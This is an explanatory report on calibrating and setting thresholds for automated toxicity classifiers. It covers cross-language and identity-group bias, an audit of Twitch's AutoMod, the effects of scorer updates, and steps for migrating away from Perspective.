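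Recalibration is most useful when the classifier still ranks texts well. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) tested a toxicity model on 7,599 comments from another platform, which people had labelled for hate speech. The area under the ROC curve was 0.81, so a random hateful comment outscored a random harmless one 81% of the time. But the average calibration error was 29 percentage points, so a threshold chosen by probability would have failed badly even though the model was still useful.

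In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Surana (2026) found that a small language model trained on news comments had an ROC area of 0.940 on similar comments but only 0.564 on the social media posts in HateXplain. Recalibration cannot fix this, and no threshold works well, because the model ranks those posts little better than chance. Different definitions of toxicity may explain part of the drop. Surana counted only hate speech as toxic in HateXplain, so offensive posts that the model had probably learned to flag counted as harmless.

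### Other languages, countries and times

A score can mean different things in different languages, and the clearest evidence of this concerns German. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) translated 10,000 German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English and scored both versions with Perspective. The German version typically scored 0.085 higher. With a cut-off of 0.7, a platform would have removed ten times more tweets in German than in English. Across all cut-offs, the median increase in removals was about 430%.

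The lower English scores don't seem to come from translation softening the insults. Italian tweets scored about the same after translation into English, and Italian tweets translated into German again scored higher. Perspective also gave more than 10% of tweets from German-speaking countries one of a few exact scores. If a threshold were close to one of these scores, moving it slightly could change how many tweets are classified.

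The bias can run in either direction. Hartmann and colleagues cite an abusive Hindi word that Perspective scored at 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. In *From One to Many* (2024), 34 of 50 toxic English sentences scored higher after translation into Portuguese.

Countries that share a language can still have very different base rates. Tonneau and colleagues found that 0.2% of Kenyan tweets and 1.7% of Indian ones were hateful. A classifier with a recall of 50% and a false positive rate of 0.5% in both countries would have a precision of about 17% in Kenya and 63% in India.

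The best threshold can also differ between datasets for reasons that are hard to separate. In the study of romance-game communities, Perspective's best threshold was 0.28 on Weibo and 0.20 on Reddit. The best threshold for Llama's forecasts differed between the two GitHub datasets.

Platforms can watch for such changes without labelling anything. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes a system that compares new texts with a classifier's training data and tracks the classifier's predictions. When the system was tested on a move from Jigsaw's comments to DynaHate, a collection of texts that people wrote to fool hate speech classifiers, the measure of change in the texts reached 0.28, just below the alarm level of 0.30. But the share of texts the classifier called toxic rose by 17 percentage points, and the estimated risk of misses rose too. More than half of DynaHate is hateful, so more toxic predictions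 were to be expected. Such a system can detect a change, but the platform still needs labels to find out what changed. Retraining on a selection of difficult examples substantially improved recall.

### How one threshold affects different groups

A platform's overall false positive rate can hide large differences between its users. Suppose a tenth of the invented platform's harmless conversations are in a dialect that the classifier scores too high. If the classifier flags 2% of those conversations and 0.33% of the other harmless ones, the overall rate is still 0.5%, but conversations in the dialect account for 40% of false flags.

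Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that Perspective and academic classifiers have this problem with African American English. In Jigsaw's early tests, Perspective scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. It also missed much of the hate directed at marginalised groups. Outsiders can measure these differences but can't explain them, because Jigsaw did not document who rated the training comments.

Surana used 20,000 news comments to measure the effect of identity mentions. The next table shows how much more often the standard model, at a threshold of 0.5, misclassified comments that mention a group than comments that mention none. These errors include both misses and false alarms.

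| Comments that mention | Number | Extra errors, percentage points | Calibration error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| white people | 276 | 19.9 | 8.7 |
| Black people | 146 | 16.7 | 9.5 |
| gay or lesbian people | 129 | 16.5 | 9.6 |
| Muslims | 247 | 9.3 | 7.1 |
| Christians | 474 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| women | 566 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| no identity | 18,217 | 0 | 1.0 |

Over the whole test set, the calibration error was only 1.3 points, because 91% of the comments mentioned no identity. Some of the larger errors for small groups are probably noise, since with few comments in each score range, the share of toxic ones differs from the score by chance even if the model is perfectly calibrated. Chance is less likely to explain the ranking problem. When Surana compared harmless comments that mention white people with toxic comments that mention no identity, the harmless comment had the higher score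 in about 22% of pairs.

Sending uncertain cases to people did not solve the problem either. When the model left the least certain 30% of comments undecided, its overall error rate fell from 5.4% to 0.8% on the rest, but the error rate for comments mentioning white people remained 11 points above the background rate. Many of the model's mistakes had high-confidence scores, such as the 0.91 it gave the harmless comment "His skin is white like the Clintons".

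### The Twitch audit

AutoMod, a tool on the live-streaming platform Twitch, holds suspicious chat messages for a moderator. Streamers can set each of its filters to one of five levels, from no filtering to maximum. For *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) had bots post more than 107,000 comments from four English datasets in the researchers' own private streams. They turned on all the filters for discrimination and slurs at the maximum level and recorded which messages got through. The false positive rates in the next table are calculated from the published results.

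| Dataset | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBIC, mostly real social media posts | 19% | 9% | 42% |
| DynaHate, written to fool classifiers | 41% | 41% | 54% |
| ToxiGen, machine-written hate without slurs | 7% | 2% | 86% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus, tweets | 6% | 3% | 70% |
| All four | 22% | 16% | 56% |

The same setting produced false positive rates from 2% to 41%. On DynaHate, AutoMod blocked harmless and hateful texts at the same rate, so its precision equalled the share of hateful texts in the dataset. The SBIC result may be slightly too harsh on AutoMod, because Shukla and colleagues counted a post as hateful only if all its annotators found it offensive. Some of the "false" positives were therefore posts that some readers would want blocked.

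AutoMod relied heavily on slurs. When researchers took 110 offensive posts it had missed and replaced the names of groups with slurs for those groups, AutoMod blocked all 110. It did not seem to use the conversation as context, since it blocked the same 35 of 100 hateful messages whether or not harmless messages appeared between them.

To test how Twitch's AutoMod handles harmless uses of sensitive words, Shukla and colleagues chose 20 phrases and had GPT-4o write educational or empowering sentences with them, such as "We love you just the way you are". Twitch's guidelines allow sensitive words in an empowering context when the intent is clear. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at the middle level ("some filtering") and 98.5% at the maximum. The researchers picked the phrases for being sensitive, so these rates are a poor guide to how often AutoMod blocks harmless messages in ordinary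 chat.

Raising the level didn't help much with hate that contains no slurs. On the Implicit Hate Corpus, recall was 5.3% at the lowest active level, 6.3% at the middle one and 6.4% at the maximum. A streamer who moved from the middle level to the maximum would therefore catch almost none of the implicit hate missed before, but would block even more of the empowering sentences. Twitch needs a classifier that better accounts for how people use these words.

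### Separate thresholds for groups and communities

Separate thresholds are most justified when the scores have shifted but still rank posts correctly. If a scorer consistently rates German posts too high, whatever they say, a higher threshold for German corrects the error. This is practical because software can usually identify a post's language, and a platform can collect enough labelled examples to set a threshold for each major language. Separate thresholds also make sense for communities with different norms, especially if their own moderators choose them.

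Separate thresholds for dialects or identity groups are harder to justify. A platform would have to infer who is writing, which creates privacy risks and further errors. If it instead raised the threshold for every post that mentions Muslims, it would flag fewer harmless posts about Islam but also miss more abuse of Muslims.

Surana's results suggest that such thresholds may achieve little. Choosing a separate threshold for each identity to reduce the difference in errors lowered the extra errors for comments about white people by only 0.2 points, from 19.9 to 19.7, and raised those for comments about Muslims from 9.3 to 11.2. However, the test measured total errors. A platform can nearly always bring a group's false positive rate down to the average by raising that group's threshold, if it accepts lower recall for that group.

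The platform also has to decide which measure should be equal across groups. If two groups have the same recall and false positive rate but different base rates, precision is lower for the group with less toxicity. Making precision equal would require a stricter threshold for that group, so the system would miss more of its toxic conversations.

Retraining a model can improve its ranking but may create new errors among the highest scores. When Surana gave comments from small groups more weight in training, the model got better at ranking harmless comments about white people below toxic comments that mention no identity. But the share of those harmless comments that scored above 0.9 rose from 0.5% to 10.4%, so a platform that automatically deletes comments above 0.9 would have wrongly deleted more of them with the retrained model. Surana's groups were small and the study used only one kind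 of model, but any platform can run the same check at the thresholds it uses.

### When the scorer changes

A threshold can also fail on the platform where it was set, when the company that supplies the scores updates its model. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw retrained Perspective without giving users fixed versions or a list of changes, and that it announced only some of the updates, and only in a group. A platform that keeps its cut-off at 0.7 could therefore start flagging different comments.

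Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect of such updates. They rescored about 99,000 sentence openings from a dataset that other researchers had built with Perspective by 2020. The number of openings scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46% (the paper reports 49%). The number of complete sentences scoring at least 0.75 fell from 25,000 to about 5,200.

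Ordinary traffic would probably have shown a smaller drop. The dataset had equal numbers of sentences from each quarter of the scale, so it contained a larger share of sentences that the old model had scored high, including some it had scored too high. A new model would tend to give those overestimated sentences lower scores even if it was no more lenient in general. Still, a researcher who compared old scores with new ones could easily have concluded that people had become more polite.

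OpenAI's *Moderation* warns users of the company's free moderation service that rules based on the model's scores "may need recalibration over time", because the company plans to upgrade the model continuously. An earlier upgrade changed what the scores meant. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* says the new model's scores were calibrated to reflect the likelihood that content matches a category, so a cut-off chosen for the old scores would not necessarily suit the new ones.

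Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmarks keep a fixed set of texts and rescore it regularly. A platform can do the same with a few thousand old conversations. Since the conversations stay the same, any change in their scores means the model has changed.

### Replacing Perspective

Perspective users will need another scorer after 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw offers no direct help with migration. Copying the old threshold to a new service would be a mistake, because even Perspective's own models needed different settings. Discourse explains that Perspective's standard toxicity model would flag a friendly remark containing a swear word at the default threshold, while the severe toxicity model would not.

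The possible replacements for Perspective also measure different things. Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's competition data and so uses much of the same definition of toxicity, but it covers 7 languages instead of Perspective's 18. OpenAI's service has categories such as harassment and hate, but none for toxicity in general. Other models take a written policy as part of the prompt, so rewording the policy can change the results. Perspective processed only the first 501 characters of a text, according to Hartmann and colleagues, so a model that processes the full text may score long posts quite differently.

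A platform that switches should redo its thresholds in roughly this order:

1. Save Perspective's scores for a sample of recent conversations before the service closes, together with the date and the thresholds in use.
2. Score the same conversations with the new model, and choose a provisional threshold that produces about as many flags as before. This keeps the reviewers' workload steady but does not guarantee the same precision.
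3. Label conversations that only one of the two systems flags. Suppose each flags 1,490 conversations and they agree on 1,100. If 30% of the 390 flagged only by the old system are toxic, and 50% of the 390 flagged only by the new one, the new system makes 78 more correct flags and its precision is five percentage points higher. The shared flags don't affect the difference.
4. Repeat the comparison for every action that has its own threshold, such as a warning or a deletion, and for each major language. Check harmless posts that mention identities or use a dialect separately.
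5. Rescore old conversations with the new model before comparing toxicity across the switch. Otherwise a change of scorer in January 2027 could look like a change in how people behave.

A platform that misses the deadline can still label its old flags, but it can't find out how Perspective would have scored new conversations. Hartmann and colleagues published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which at least allows a comparison on public data. Those datasets have their own base rates and definitions, so the platform should still set its final threshold on its own conversations.
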